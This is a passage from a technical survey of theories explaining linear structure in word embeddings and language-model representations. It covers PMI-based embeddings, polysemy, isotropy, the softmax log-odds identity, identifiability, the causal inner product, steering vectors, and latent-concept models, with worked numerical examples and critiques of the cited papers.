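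"A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings" measures the spread of word vectors with singular values, which indicate how far the vectors extend along each of d perpendicular directions. For the paper's own vectors, the quadratic mean of the singular values was 34.3 and the smallest was 11, a ratio of about 3. The ratio was 1.4 for GloVe, 3.1 for skip-gram and 10.1 for CBOW. The random-walk model also predicts that a vector's squared length rises linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency. The correlation was 0.75 for the paper's vectors and much weaker for the other methods, which have more adjustable parameters.

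Their vectors were 71 percent accurate on the standard analogy test, compared with 70 percent for skip-gram, 73 for GloVe and 74 for CBOW. They were less accurate on questions about grammar than on questions about meaning, probably because the model ignores word order.

In the most direct check, Arora and colleagues collected the difference vectors for each of 14 relations and computed the single direction that best summarizes them. The average cosine between a difference vector and this direction was 0.51, ranging from 0.35 to 0.72 across relations. The average cosine with the second-best direction was only 0.035, which they took to mean that everything beyond the first direction is random noise. That second figure is weak evidence, because the two directions are singular vectors, and when all the differences have similar components along the first, their components along the second must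 nearly cancel out on average.

A cosine of 0.51 shows that the shared direction is real, but that direction accounts for only about a quarter of a typical difference vector's squared length. Two differences with nothing else in common would then have a cosine of about 0.26 with each other, an angle of 75 degrees. This agrees with Fournier and Dunbar's report of angles closer to a right angle than to zero. Because most of each difference vector is noise, estimating the shared direction from several pairs should work better than using one pair, and it did. Accuracy rose from 71 to 79 percent when the program could group the test's own word pairs by relation, and to 73 percent when it had to find similar pairs among neighbouring words.

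### Words with several senses

"Tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match, but a word-embedding model gives it only one vector. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) showed that, under a variant of the random-walk model, this vector is a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word.

In the variant, c comes from a Gaussian distribution that may favour some directions, and all the words in a window share the same c. Given a single word w, the expected discourse vector is a fixed matrix times v(w). Given a whole window, it is another fixed matrix times the sum of the window's word vectors. Averaging the second expectation over all windows that contain w must give the first. It follows that

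v(w) ≈ A · m(w)

where m(w) is the average word vector in the windows around w, and the matrix A is the same for every word.

Now suppose that 60 percent of the occurrences of "tie" refer to clothing and 40 percent to a drawn match. Then m(tie) is 0.6 times the average over the clothing windows plus 0.4 times the average over the sports windows. Multiplying each of those averages by A gives the vector that the sense would have if it were a word of its own, so

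v(tie) ≈ 0.6·v(tie as clothing) + 0.4·v(tie as match)

To test the first step, Arora and colleagues fitted A to two thirds of a set of GloVe vectors and predicted the remaining third from the surrounding text. The average cosine between predicted and actual vectors was between 0.94 and 0.96, depending on the amount of text, compared with about 0.58 without A.

Arora and colleagues used artificial ambiguous words to test whether an ambiguous word's vector is a sum of its sense vectors. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both members of each pair with one new token throughout the corpus, and trained vectors for the new tokens. With 1,000 pairs, the cosine between the trained vector and the predicted sum was 0.91 for GloVe and 0.72 for the random-walk vectors. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 percent of the vocabulary, the cosines were 0.77 and 0.75. Real senses are harder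 to test because nobody has labelled them throughout a large corpus. Arora and colleagues instead built sense vectors from dictionary definitions and example sentences. The cosine between a word's vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors was 0.72 to 0.76.

A word's vector alone doesn't determine its senses, because any vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for about 2,000 directions, shared by the whole vocabulary, such that each word vector is close to a weighted sum of at most five of them. One direction for "tie" had "trousers" and "blouse" as its nearest words, another had "scoreline" and "goalless", and a third had "wires" and "cables". In a test of picking a word's true senses from 20 candidates, 65 percent of the method's choices were right, and it found 75 percent of the true senses. Non-native English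 speakers did about as well.

This result explains how one vector can hold several meanings that can still be recovered. Because it is about sums, it doesn't establish any of the three senses of linearity.

Adding word vectors works less well for phrases, because "complex number" means more than "complex" plus "number". *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (Frandsen and Ge, 2019) allows the discourse vector to produce two grammatically linked words together, so the phrase's vector becomes v(a) + v(b) plus a correction that depends on both words. For "civil war", plain addition retrieved general words such as "military" and "army", while the corrected vector retrieved "Crimean" and "Liberian". The measured gains were small. On adjective–noun phrases, a scaled-down correction raised the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.446 to 0.460, but the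 full correction made the results worse.

### Do word vectors fill the sphere?

The PMI formula and the account of analogies both rely on isotropy, but several studies found that real word vectors lack it. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) examined published vectors from several methods and found that the average vector was never close to zero. Its length was 31 percent of the typical vector's length for the random-walk model's own vectors and 54 percent for skip-gram. After they subtracted the average, around ten of the 300 dimensions still held much of the remaining length, and the strongest of these largely reflected word frequency.

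These findings differ from the near-constant Z(c) of 2015 because the two tests used different directions. A random direction in 300 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular one, so a random sample misses the few directions in which the vocabulary is lopsided. Mu and Viswanath evaluated Z(c) along the vectors' own principal directions. The smallest value was 0.7 times the largest for word2vec, the software that implements skip-gram and CBOW, and 0.065 times the largest for GloVe. GloVe's vectors are about four times as long as word2vec's, which exaggerates the contrast. The lopsided directions would rarely matter if the topics of real texts covered the sphere evenly, but even coverage isn't guaranteed.

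Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that skip-gram's word vectors all pointed roughly the same way, in a narrow cone, and its context vectors pointed the opposite way. GloVe's vectors formed no such cone, and its word and context vectors were nearly copies of each other. Skip-gram's cone came from its training method. At the start of training, the model gives every pair a probability near one half, so five fake neighbours push the word and context vectors apart about five times as hard as one real neighbour pulls them together. When Mimno and Thompson raised the number of fake neighbours from 1 to 15, the vectors became more concentrated. A model with one vector per word therefore describes GloVe better than skip-gram.

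The cone has only a small effect on analogies, because subtracting one word vector from another removes any component that all the vectors share. Removing the average vector and the few strongest directions improved Mu and Viswanath's analogy scores by less than one percentage point. They also proposed a weaker assumption, that the vectors are isotropic around a point a short distance from the origin, and reported a proof that the link to PMI still holds. Skip-gram vectors fit even this assumption poorly because their average is large.

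Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, raised an objection that subtracting an average cannot resolve. If PMI is the inner product of isotropic d-dimensional vectors, the PMI table has d nonzero eigenvalues, all nearly equal. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the table one independent pattern accounts for, so no pattern should matter much more than another. In Wikipedia text, however, the eigenvalues vary widely. The patterns with the largest eigenvalues also have recognizable meanings that correlate with analogy relations, which would be a coincidence if the space had no preferred directions. Korchinski and colleagues replace the sphere with a space built from word attributes.

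The 2015 paper partly answers this objection. Arora and colleagues note that their proofs do not need a perfect sphere, only that Z(c) be nearly constant for almost all c and that the smallest singular value be at least a fixed fraction of the typical one. Eigenvalues correspond to squared singular values, so the measured ratio of 11 to 34.3 allows the smallest eigenvalue to be a tenth of the average. These weaker conditions allow an uneven spectrum but do not predict one. They also do not explain why the strongest patterns should be the ones that carry meaning, so the second half of the objection remains unanswered.

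### The discourse vector in a transformer

A language model's softmax formula has the same form as the random-walk model's word probability, with the context embedding f(x) in place of c and the unembedding g(y) in place of v(w). If f(x) also behaved like a discourse vector, the theorem would carry over to a transformer's output layer. More frequent tokens would have longer unembeddings, and the inner product of two unembeddings would track the PMI of their tokens at short range. Difference vectors would be parallel wherever the ratio condition held, and Park and colleagues found them approximately parallel in LLaMA-2. The context embedding would be close to a rescaled average of the recent tokens' vectors, because Arora and colleagues show that this average is the most probable discourse vector given the words.

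The protection against noise would be weaker than for word vectors. With 4,000 dimensions and 100,000 tokens, √(d/n) is 0.2 instead of 0.066. Isotropy is also uncertain. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) reports that Ethayarajh found in 2019 that random activations of BERT and GPT-2, two early transformers, have an average cosine close to 1, which suggests that they lie in a narrow cone. Later work disputed that measure because the average cosine approaches 1 whenever the mean is far from the origin, however the activations are distributed around the mean.

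Slow drift is the assumption that a transformer most clearly violates. After "She moved to New", f(x) has to make "York" likely, and one token later a comma or a preposition. Attention, the part of each layer that lets one position use the vectors at earlier positions, makes such changes easy. A name from hundreds of tokens back can affect one prediction and not the next. f(x) can therefore jump between neighbouring positions, and c can no longer be used in place of c′.

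A jump alone would not prevent parallel differences. If c and c′ were jointly Gaussian with mean zero and Z were still constant, the derivation would give PMI(w, w′) = v(w)ᵀK v(w′), where the matrix K contains the covariances between consecutive discourse vectors. Slow drift is the special case in which K is the identity matrix divided by d. PMI is no longer a plain inner product, but matching ratios still imply equal differences as long as K is invertible and the word vectors span the space.

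A harder problem is that a transformer computes each context embedding from the preceding tokens. In the random-walk model, the word produced at one step does not affect where c goes next, so consecutive words are independent given c and c′. In a transformer, the token "New" helps point the next context embedding toward "York". The probability of the pair then no longer splits into the two factors that the derivation starts from, and no choice of K fixes this. A theory of concept directions in language models therefore cannot rely on assumptions about how f(x) moves through a text, and the softmax formula is the natural place to start.

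## 2021–2025: what a softmax output layer fixes about its vectors

Dividing the softmax probabilities of two tokens in the same context cancels the sum over the vocabulary, which is the same for both. Taking the logarithm leaves

log [ p(y₁|x) / p(y₀|x) ] = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀))

So the log-odds of "queen" against "king" after any text equal the inner product of the context embedding f(x) and the pair's difference vector. This identity is exact, unlike the random-walk model's PMI formula, and it holds no matter how much f(x) changes from one token to the next.

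### Reading and steering at the output

Suppose the differences for gender are parallel, so that each male–female pair has g(y₁) − g(y₀) = αu with its own positive α. The log-odds of the female word are then α·(f(x)·u). As Park and colleagues point out, f(x)·u therefore determines which word the model favours in every pair. This makes gender linearly readable in a narrow sense. f(x)·u gives the gender of the word the model would choose if limited to a pair, which may differ from the gender of the person the text is about.

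Adding a vector s to f(x) changes the log-odds by s·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) = α·(s·u), whatever the context. Any s with a positive inner product with u therefore shifts every pair toward the female word, so parallel differences make the concept steerable at the output layer. To leave another concept unchanged, s must also be perpendicular to that concept's direction.

A small example shows why u itself may be the wrong vector to add. Four tokens lie in a plane, with g(king) = (0, 0), g(queen) = (1, 1), g(roi) = (2, 0) and g(reine) = (3, 1), where "roi" and "reine" are French for "king" and "queen". The gender difference is (1, 1) in both languages, and the English–French difference is (2, 0) for both genders. Let f(x) = (−2, 1).

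| Added to f(x) | king | queen | roi | reine | Either French word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.718 | 0.264 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| (0, 2) | 0.264 | 0.718 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| (1, 1) | 0.237 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.119 |

Adding either (0, 2) or the gender difference (1, 1) raises the log-odds of the female word from −1 to 1 in each language. Adding (1, 1) also makes a French word more than six times as likely, while adding (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the English–French difference, leaves that probability unchanged.

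A vector can change one concept without changing a given set of others only if that concept's direction is not a linear combination of the others' directions. With more concepts than dimensions, this condition will usually fail, and steering will then have some side effects.

### What the loss leaves free

The training loss depends on the vectors only through the scores f(x)·g(y). For any invertible matrix A, replace every f(x) by Af(x) and every g(y) by A⁻ᵀg(y), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The scores stay the same:

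(Af(x))·(A⁻ᵀg(y)) = f(x)ᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg(y) = f(x)·g(y)

Adding one constant vector to every g(y) also changes no prediction, since it raises all the scores in a context by the same amount.

This transformation keeps parallel differences parallel, because if one difference vector is α times another, it is still α times the other after multiplication by A⁻ᵀ. But the transformation can change angles. For example, if A stretches the second coordinate by a factor of 3, A⁻ᵀ shrinks it by the same factor, and the perpendicular differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (1, 1/3) and (1, −1/3). Their cosine is now (1 − 1/9)/(1 + 1/9) = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, although the model's predictions are unchanged. The transformation can also change lengths and principal components, but not the number of dimensions that a set of differences spans.

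The loss therefore gives no reason to expect the gender and language directions to be perpendicular in the ordinary sense, or the cosine between two concept directions to be informative. In practice such cosines often are, and Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent can favour nearly perpendicular directions. The architecture may also restrict the choice of A. LLaMA-2's final rescaling confines all its context embeddings to an ellipsoid whose axes lie along the coordinates, and for most choices of A no setting of that rescaling could produce Af(x).

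Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in one trained model are facts about that model. But they argue that researchers must show the angles are stable across training runs before attributing them to anything more general.

### What equally good models share

Two models could also make the same predictions without any matrix A relating them. In 2021 Roeder, Metz and Kingma gave conditions that rule this out, and *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) restated and extended their result. The main condition, diversity, requires that the context embeddings span all d dimensions and that the differences g(y) − g(y₀) from some fixed token y₀ do too.

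The argument needs only the log-odds identity. Choose d tokens whose differences from y₀ are linearly independent, and make these differences the rows of a matrix G. The log-odds of the chosen tokens against y₀ are then the entries of Gf(x). Let a second model with the same number of dimensions have vectors f̃ and g̃, and form the matrix G̃ from the same tokens. If both models make the same predictions in every context, Gf(x) = G̃f̃(x), and therefore

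f(x) = G⁻¹G̃ f̃(x) = M f̃(x)

with one matrix M for all contexts. Since the vectors f(x) span the space, M is invertible. Substituting this back into the log-odds gives g(y) − g(y₀) = M⁻ᵀ(g̃(y) − g̃(y₀)) for every token. Apart from a constant added to the unembeddings, the transformation A is thus the only freedom left. If gender has parallel differences in one of these models, it has them in all of them.

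Without diversity, some components of f(x) have no effect on the predictions. For example, if all the unembedding differences in a three-dimensional model lie in a plane, changing the component of f(x) perpendicular to that plane never changes a probability. Two models could then make identical predictions even if one stores the language of the text in that component and the other stores a complicated function of the whole context. A linear probe on that component would recover the language from the first model but not from the second.

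Marconato and colleagues therefore separate out the part of the space that affects the inner products. They prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear map relates their vectors within that part, even if the models have different numbers of dimensions. Vector differences that are parallel in one model are then also parallel in the other within this part, but may not be outside it.

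They prove a similar result for questions put to the model. Let s be a text and q the query "Is the text written in English?" The model represents q linearly if, in the directions that matter for the answer, f(s followed by q) is a fixed matrix times f(s) plus a fixed vector. A linear probe on f(s) can then reproduce the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give after reading the question. As long as this linear property involves only the part of the space that affects predictions, either all models with the same predictions have it or none do.

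These theorems require two models to make exactly the same predictions for every token in every context. Real models trained on the same text make similar predictions at best. Marconato and colleagues also note that a softmax model cannot fit real text perfectly, because it gives every string a nonzero probability and many strings never occur in real text. Their analysis covers only models with the same vocabulary.

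The theorem also does not explain why researchers often see parallel differences after projecting the full vectors onto their main directions of variation. It allows large distortions in the coordinates that do not affect predictions, and these would dominate such a projection. Marconato and colleagues suggest that trained models may satisfy the diversity condition after all, or that the architecture or the training algorithm selects well-behaved models among the equivalent ones.

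### The causal inner product

Training does not determine angles, so Park and colleagues proposed choosing a measure of angle that fits the concepts' meanings. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Gender and English–French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. English–French and English–Russian are not, because a word cannot vary freely in both. Their measure, called a causal inner product, makes the directions of separable concepts perpendicular.

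Finding such an inner product concept by concept would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that if someone draws a token at random from the vocabulary, its position on one concept is uncorrelated with its position on a separable one. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, Cov(g), which anyone can compute from the output layer, determines the inner product up to d positive numbers that set the scale of each concept. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these numbers. They set them all to 1, which gives the inner product of two difference vectors a and b as

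⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ b

This is the ordinary inner product after whitening, a linear transformation that makes the coordinates of the token vectors uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. This inner product does not depend on the arbitrary matrix A. In the earlier example, suppose the covariance was the identity matrix before the change of coordinates. Afterwards, the covariance has 1 and 1/9 on the diagonal, and its inverse has 1 and 9. The inner product of (1, 1/3) and (1, −1/3) is then 1 − 9/9 = 0, so the two differences are perpendicular again.

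The formula also turns a concept direction u into a steering vector, Cov(g)⁻¹u, whose inner product with a separable concept's direction is zero by construction. For the four tokens in the table above, the covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Multiplying the gender difference (1, 1) by the inverse gives (0, 4), the same direction as the earlier vector (0, 2), which did not change the probability of French. The formula gives this direction because the four tokens contain each combination of gender and language once. If "reine" were missing from the vocabulary, the formula would give (1.5, 4.5), which would also make French more likely when added.

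Park and colleagues tested the inner product on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Of their 27 concepts, 22 came from BATS, four were pairs of languages, and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular. Most of the exceptions were related concepts, such as the ten that concern verb forms. Capitalization overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish, perhaps because the two languages have similar capitalization rules. Park and colleagues also applied the French–Spanish direction, computed from pairs of translated words, to the context embeddings of French and Spanish Wikipedia passages. It separated the two languages, and the gender direction did not.

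Adding increasing multiples of the gender steering vector to the context embedding of "Long live the" changed the most probable next token from "king" to "queen", and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. In other plots, the same vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" but barely changed those of "King" against "king". These plots are weaker evidence than they appear. By the log-odds identity, the shift is the same in every context, so they show only that the steering vector has a large inner product with the difference vector for "queen" and "king" and a small one with the difference vector for "King" and "king". The change in the top token is more informative, since any of 32,000 tokens could have overtaken "king".

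*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that the method works only for binary concepts with pairs of single tokens. Truthfulness, for example, has no such pairs. The inner product is still used, for example in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which applies it to contrasts between languages.

### Hierarchical concepts and the whitening objection

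Many concepts, such as "animal", also have no natural opposite, unlike "male", which has "female". In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) therefore gave each such feature a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. A category such as {mammal, bird, fish} then becomes a polytope, a shape whose corners are the vectors of its members.

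They also derived a relation between levels of a hierarchy. Under the causal inner product, the vector from "animal" to "mammal" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal", because it changes the kind of animal without making the word more or less of an animal. They reported that results from Gemma and LLaMA-3, two families of open models, agreed with this prediction for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

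Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening produces this geometry almost regardless of the concepts. They ran the original code on Gemma with made-up categories, including one with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and obtained similar right angles and polytopes. Replacing the trained unembeddings with random ones produced the same geometry. Words for joy were also nearly perpendicular to sadness, where the researchers had expected opposite directions.

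Their explanation rests on the number of dimensions. If the vectors had at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors perpendicular, and the predicted relations would then hold for any hierarchy, even an arbitrary one. Real models have fewer dimensions than tokens, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are still nearly perpendicular. Their cosines average zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.022 for 2,000 dimensions. A small cosine between two concepts is therefore no evidence that the model represents them as separable.

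One of the hierarchical study's authors replied in the comments on an earlier version of the criticism, *the geometry of feelings and nonsense in large language*. The author conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines and described several new ones. In one, the researchers replaced each parent concept with a random one. The step from parent to child was then no longer perpendicular to the parent, which they took as evidence that high dimension alone does not produce the result.

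Lee and colleagues consider this contrast nearly trivial, and a short calculation supports them. If the vector a for "mammal" is perpendicular to the vector b for a random parent, then (a − b)·b = −|b|², so a − b cannot be perpendicular to b. If a and b also have equal length, the cosine between a − b and b is −0.71.

Another baseline shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, which destroys their meaning but keeps the list of mammals inside the list of animals. The right angles remained, which also follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the token vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, and a category's vector is the average of its members. If p is the average of m tokens and c is the average of some of those tokens, then c·p and p·p both equal 1/m. So (c − p)·p = 0, which means c − p is perpendicular to p whatever the words mean.

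The researchers then estimated the parent and child vectors from separate sets of words, so that the overlap could not produce the effect. The real vectors were still perpendicular in the required way, but the shuffled ones no longer were. This is the best evidence that the hierarchical relation reflects something the model learned.

The disagreement about joy and sadness is partly about definitions. The critics report that the original researchers, in an email exchange, described the two as causally separable because some contexts should make both words more likely. If so, their vectors should be at a right angle. The critics still worried about steering, because with perpendicular vectors, steering the model toward joy would not steer it away from sadness.

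The objection weakens the evidence from the many near-zero inner products between unrelated concepts, since whitening and high dimension make unrelated vectors nearly perpendicular anyway. But these two factors don't explain why the differences king–queen and man–woman are parallel. Related concepts in LLaMA-2 also overlap more than chance would produce.

### What parallel differences require of the text

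The log-odds identity also shows when parallel differences arise. Marconato and colleagues prove that, in the part of the space that affects predictions, the differences of two pairs are parallel exactly when the log-odds of one pair are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the other in every context. For gender, this means

log [ p(queen|x) / p(king|x) ] = β · log [ p(woman|x) / p(man|x) ] for every text x

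This is the same ratio condition as in the word-vector theories, but with whole contexts in place of single context words. Exact agreement is just as implausible here, and texts about bees are again an obvious exception. Golechha and colleagues make a related point about the definition of a concept, since "king" and "queen" also differ as playing cards.

A softmax layer can represent text whether or not it satisfies the condition. In the four-token example, moving "reine" from (3, 1) to (3, −1) makes the gender differences point in different directions, and the result is still a valid model that training could reach on suitable data. Park and colleagues assume that a concept has parallel differences and derive what follows for reading and steering at the last layer. Marconato and colleagues show which linear properties equally good models must share, but leave it to future work to prove why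 such properties emerge. The explanation must be either that regularities in the text make the log-odds nearly proportional, or that training tends to line up the differences even when the log-odds are not nearly proportional. Jiang and colleagues pursue both possibilities, using a model in which hidden binary concepts generate the next token.

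## 2024–2026: concepts as hidden variables behind the next token

Jiang and colleagues try to explain matching log-odds by how text is generated. In their model, hidden concepts determine each token, and the context reveals some of those concepts, so predicting the next token amounts to guessing the rest.

### Contexts that fix some concepts and leave others open

The model has m concepts, C₁ to C_m, each with the value 0 or 1. They are latent variables, unobserved quantities that generate the observed words. The concepts may depend on one another, and these dependencies are represented by a graph in which each concept is independent of the rest once the values of its neighbours are known. Each combination c of concept values has a different token, so the token determines the value of every concept.

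A context usually reveals less. Jiang and colleagues use the example "The ruler of a kingdom is a". Every combination that could go with this text has royalty switched on, so the context fixes royalty. Rulers can be male or female, so gender stays unknown, and the next token is "king" if it turns out to be 0 and "queen" if it turns out to be 1. In general, if c is the combination that belongs to token y,

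p(y|x) = P(C = c | the concepts that x fixes)

Only the concepts in the text matter. Each concept can be 0, 1 or unknown in a context, but must be 0 or 1 in a token, so three concepts give 27 kinds of context and eight tokens. The model learns one vector f(d) for each kind of context d and one vector g(c) for each token c.

The table shows a smaller case with two independent concepts, where 10 percent of tokens are royal and 80 percent are male.

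| Context | What it fixes | king | queen | man | woman | Log-odds, king to queen | Log-odds, man to woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am a | nothing | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| The ruler of a kingdom is a | royal | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | undefined |
| The kingdom's poorest subject is a | not royal | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | undefined | 1.39 |
| She is a | female | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | −∞ | −∞ |

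### The log-odds theorem

Fix one concept i, such as gender. For each combination c of the concepts, let Δ(c) be the difference between the unembedding with concept i set to 0 and the unembedding with it set to 1. King minus queen is one such difference and man minus woman is another. The theorem assumes that in every context that leaves i unknown, the trained model gives every such pair the log-odds that the concept has overall:

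log [ p(c with i = 0 | d) / p(c with i = 1 | d) ] = log [ P(Cᵢ = 0) / P(Cᵢ = 1) ] = L

By the softmax identity, the left side is f(d)·Δ(c). So f(d)·Δ(c) = L for every pair and every context that leaves i unknown.

Let S be the span of these context vectors f(d), and split Δ(c) into a part in S, written Δ̄(c), and a part perpendicular to S. The perpendicular part has zero inner product with each of these f(d), so Δ̄(c) also satisfies f(d)·Δ̄(c) = L.

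For a second pair, with difference Δ(c′), the vector Δ̄(c) − Δ̄(c′) lies in S and has an inner product of L − L = 0 with each of the vectors that span S. Only the zero vector has both properties, so Δ̄(c) = Δ̄(c′). Jiang and colleagues write the same argument in coordinates and conclude that the projected differences are parallel.

They limit the result to S because the true probability of "king" is zero in contexts such as "She is a", and the logarithm of zero is undefined. They therefore project out the directions of all contexts that determine the concept, and leave those directions to a separate argument about gradient descent.

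### What the proof establishes

The proof shows more than that the differences are parallel, but less than the theorem's wording suggests. Both points follow from the equation f(d)·Δ̄(c) = L, though Jiang and colleagues do not comment on either.

The projected differences are identical in both length and direction. If 80 percent of tokens are male, the inner product of this shared vector with every context that leaves gender open is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If half are male, the inner product is log 1 = 0, and the shared vector is the zero vector. The theorem still holds, because zero vectors count as parallel, but it gives no direction for gender. The zero vector also doesn't meet Jiang and colleagues' own definition of a linear concept, which requires every difference to be a positive multiple of one unit vector.

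Even when L is not zero, the shared vector has the same inner product with "I am a" as with "The ruler of a kingdom is a". It reflects only how common male words are overall. The projection removes the directions of contexts in which gender affects the prediction, such as "She is a". A probe that distinguishes contexts about women from contexts about men would have to use those directions, so the theorem does not establish linear readability. For an evenly split concept, the difference vectors are entirely perpendicular to S, so the theorem covers none of the output layer's information about the concept.

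Concepts remain partly steerable. A vector s in S has the same inner product with every difference, so adding it to the context embedding shifts the log-odds of every pair by the same amount, which is zero for an evenly split concept.

The assumption is also harder to satisfy than it looks. Jiang and colleagues justify it for independent concepts on the grounds that the true distribution is then a product, so the ratio cannot depend on the context. The two undefined entries in the table are exceptions. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", both "man" and "woman" have probability zero, so the training data do not determine a ratio between them, but the theorem still requires the model to keep them at 4 to 1. With three concepts, nine kinds of context leave gender open, but only four of them are compatible with any given pair. Two pairs that differ in both other concepts share only one compatible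 context, the one that leaves all three concepts open. Independence in the text therefore does not force the projected differences to agree, because the model must also extend the ratio to words that cannot occur.

### Concepts that depend on one another

For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues weaken the assumption to cover only contexts that leave concept i open and fix all its neighbours. The log-odds may vary with the neighbours' values. If concept i has k neighbours, they conclude that the projected differences lie in a subspace of at most 2ᵏ dimensions. With no neighbours, the limit is one dimension, as in the independent case. They connect this result with an earlier experimental finding that truthfulness in a language model takes up a small subspace instead of a single direction.

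They again prove more than they claim. The inner product of a difference with f(d) depends on the neighbours' values in the context d, but not on their values in the pair c. All pairs therefore have the same inner products with the vectors that span the space, so the projected differences are again identical. Under the stated assumption, these differences span at most one dimension, however many neighbours the concept has.

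The dependence shows up in contexts that the new projection discards. Suppose that 80 percent of royal words are male but only half of other words are. In the context "I am a", the log-odds are 1.39 for "king" against "queen" and 0 for "man" against "woman". If a model predicts this context correctly, the difference vector between "man" and "woman" is perpendicular to f(d) but the one between "king" and "queen" isn't, so the two cannot be parallel in the full space. The theorem still holds because the projection excludes "I am a", which doesn't determine whether the next word is royal.

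### Matching ratios as independence

The word-vector theories also assume matching ratios, but the shared ratio can change from one context word to the next. This variation makes the direction informative. "He" and "she" shift the ratio in opposite directions, and the difference vector encodes both shifts. The theorem of Jiang and colleagues also requires the ratio to be constant across contexts. This requirement is unnecessary, since the proof works whenever the log-odds in each context are the same for all pairs.

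The hidden variables give these ratios an interpretation. With two concepts, gender and royalty, the probability ratio of "queen" to "king" matches that of "woman" to "man" in a context x exactly when the concepts are independent given x. A question about tens of thousands of ratios thus becomes a question about whether concepts vary independently, which they plausibly do in many contexts. They do not after "In chess, the most powerful piece is the", where "queen" is far more likely than "king" but "woman" gains no such advantage over "man".

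Adding a chess concept would not solve this. "Queen" would then belong to two combinations, a ruler and a piece, and the model allows each token only one. Jiang and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity, because it guarantees pairs of tokens that differ in a single concept. Most of their results also assume that every combination has a token, and together the two assumptions are very restrictive. Fifteen binary concepts have 32,768 combinations, more than the 32,000 tokens of LLaMA-2, and the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested would need about 134 million tokens. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real vocabularies lack most combinations, and they also run simulations with incomplete sets of combinations.

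The model also simplifies by treating concepts as binary. A word's language has many possible values, and a word like "seven" has no gender, but the model must assign it one.

The rule for what a context fixes is also fragile. A context fixes royalty only if it can never occur with a combination of concepts that lacks royalty. If even one text continued "The ruler of a kingdom is a" with "man", that context would no longer fix royalty, and the model would have to treat it like "I am a" unless it fixed some other concept. Real contexts mostly give partial evidence, which the model can represent only through other concepts that the context fixes with certainty.

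Jiang and colleagues say it is stringent to require matching log-odds under every possible condition. In the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML, they attribute linearity to the loss function and gradient descent and do not mention matching log-odds.

### When the words do not reveal every concept

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, dropped the requirement that observed text reveal every concept. They note that several combinations of feelings can lead to the same words, such as "This is amazing!", and that a speaker's intention may leave no trace in the words at all. Their concepts can have any finite number of values and can influence one another in any pattern without cycles. A combination c generates both the context x and the next token y:

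p(x, y) = Σ p(c)·p(x|c)·p(y|c), where the sum runs over all combinations c

This formula makes x and y independent given c, so the hidden variables must hold everything in the context that helps predict the next token. After "She moved to New", for example, one variable must record that the last word was "New", so some of the "concepts" are not concepts in the ordinary sense.

Their result concerns the context embedding, whereas Jiang and colleagues' theorem concerns the unembeddings. It relates f(x) to the posterior p(c|x), the probability of each combination given the context. By Bayes' rule, every combination c satisfies

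p(y|x) = p(c|x)·p(y|c) / p(c|x, y)

Taking logarithms and averaging over the combinations, with weights p(c|y), gives

log p(y|x) = Σ p(c|y)·log p(c|x) + b(y) − h(y, x)

Here b(y) depends only on the token, and h(y, x) is the average of log p(c|x, y) with the same weights. Subtracting the equation for a reference token y₀ turns the left side into f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). Under the diversity condition, solving these equations for f(x) gives

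f(x) = A·log p(c|x) + b − r(x)

where log p(c|x) is the list of the log posteriors of all combinations, A is a fixed matrix, b is a fixed vector and the remainder r(x) collects the terms h. If the model predicts the true probabilities and none of them is zero, the equation is exact. The context embedding is linear in the log posterior only if r(x) is negligible.

The abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* in ICLR's records calls this linear map invertible, while the full paper says only that it is linear. The map is not invertible in general, because A has one column per combination of concept values and only as many rows as f(x) has dimensions. For example, 27 binary concepts have 134 million combinations, and a vector of 4,096 numbers cannot preserve that many independent log posteriors. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) states a version in which the list contains the log posteriors of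 the separate concepts, so 27 binary concepts take 54 entries.

### When the remainder is small

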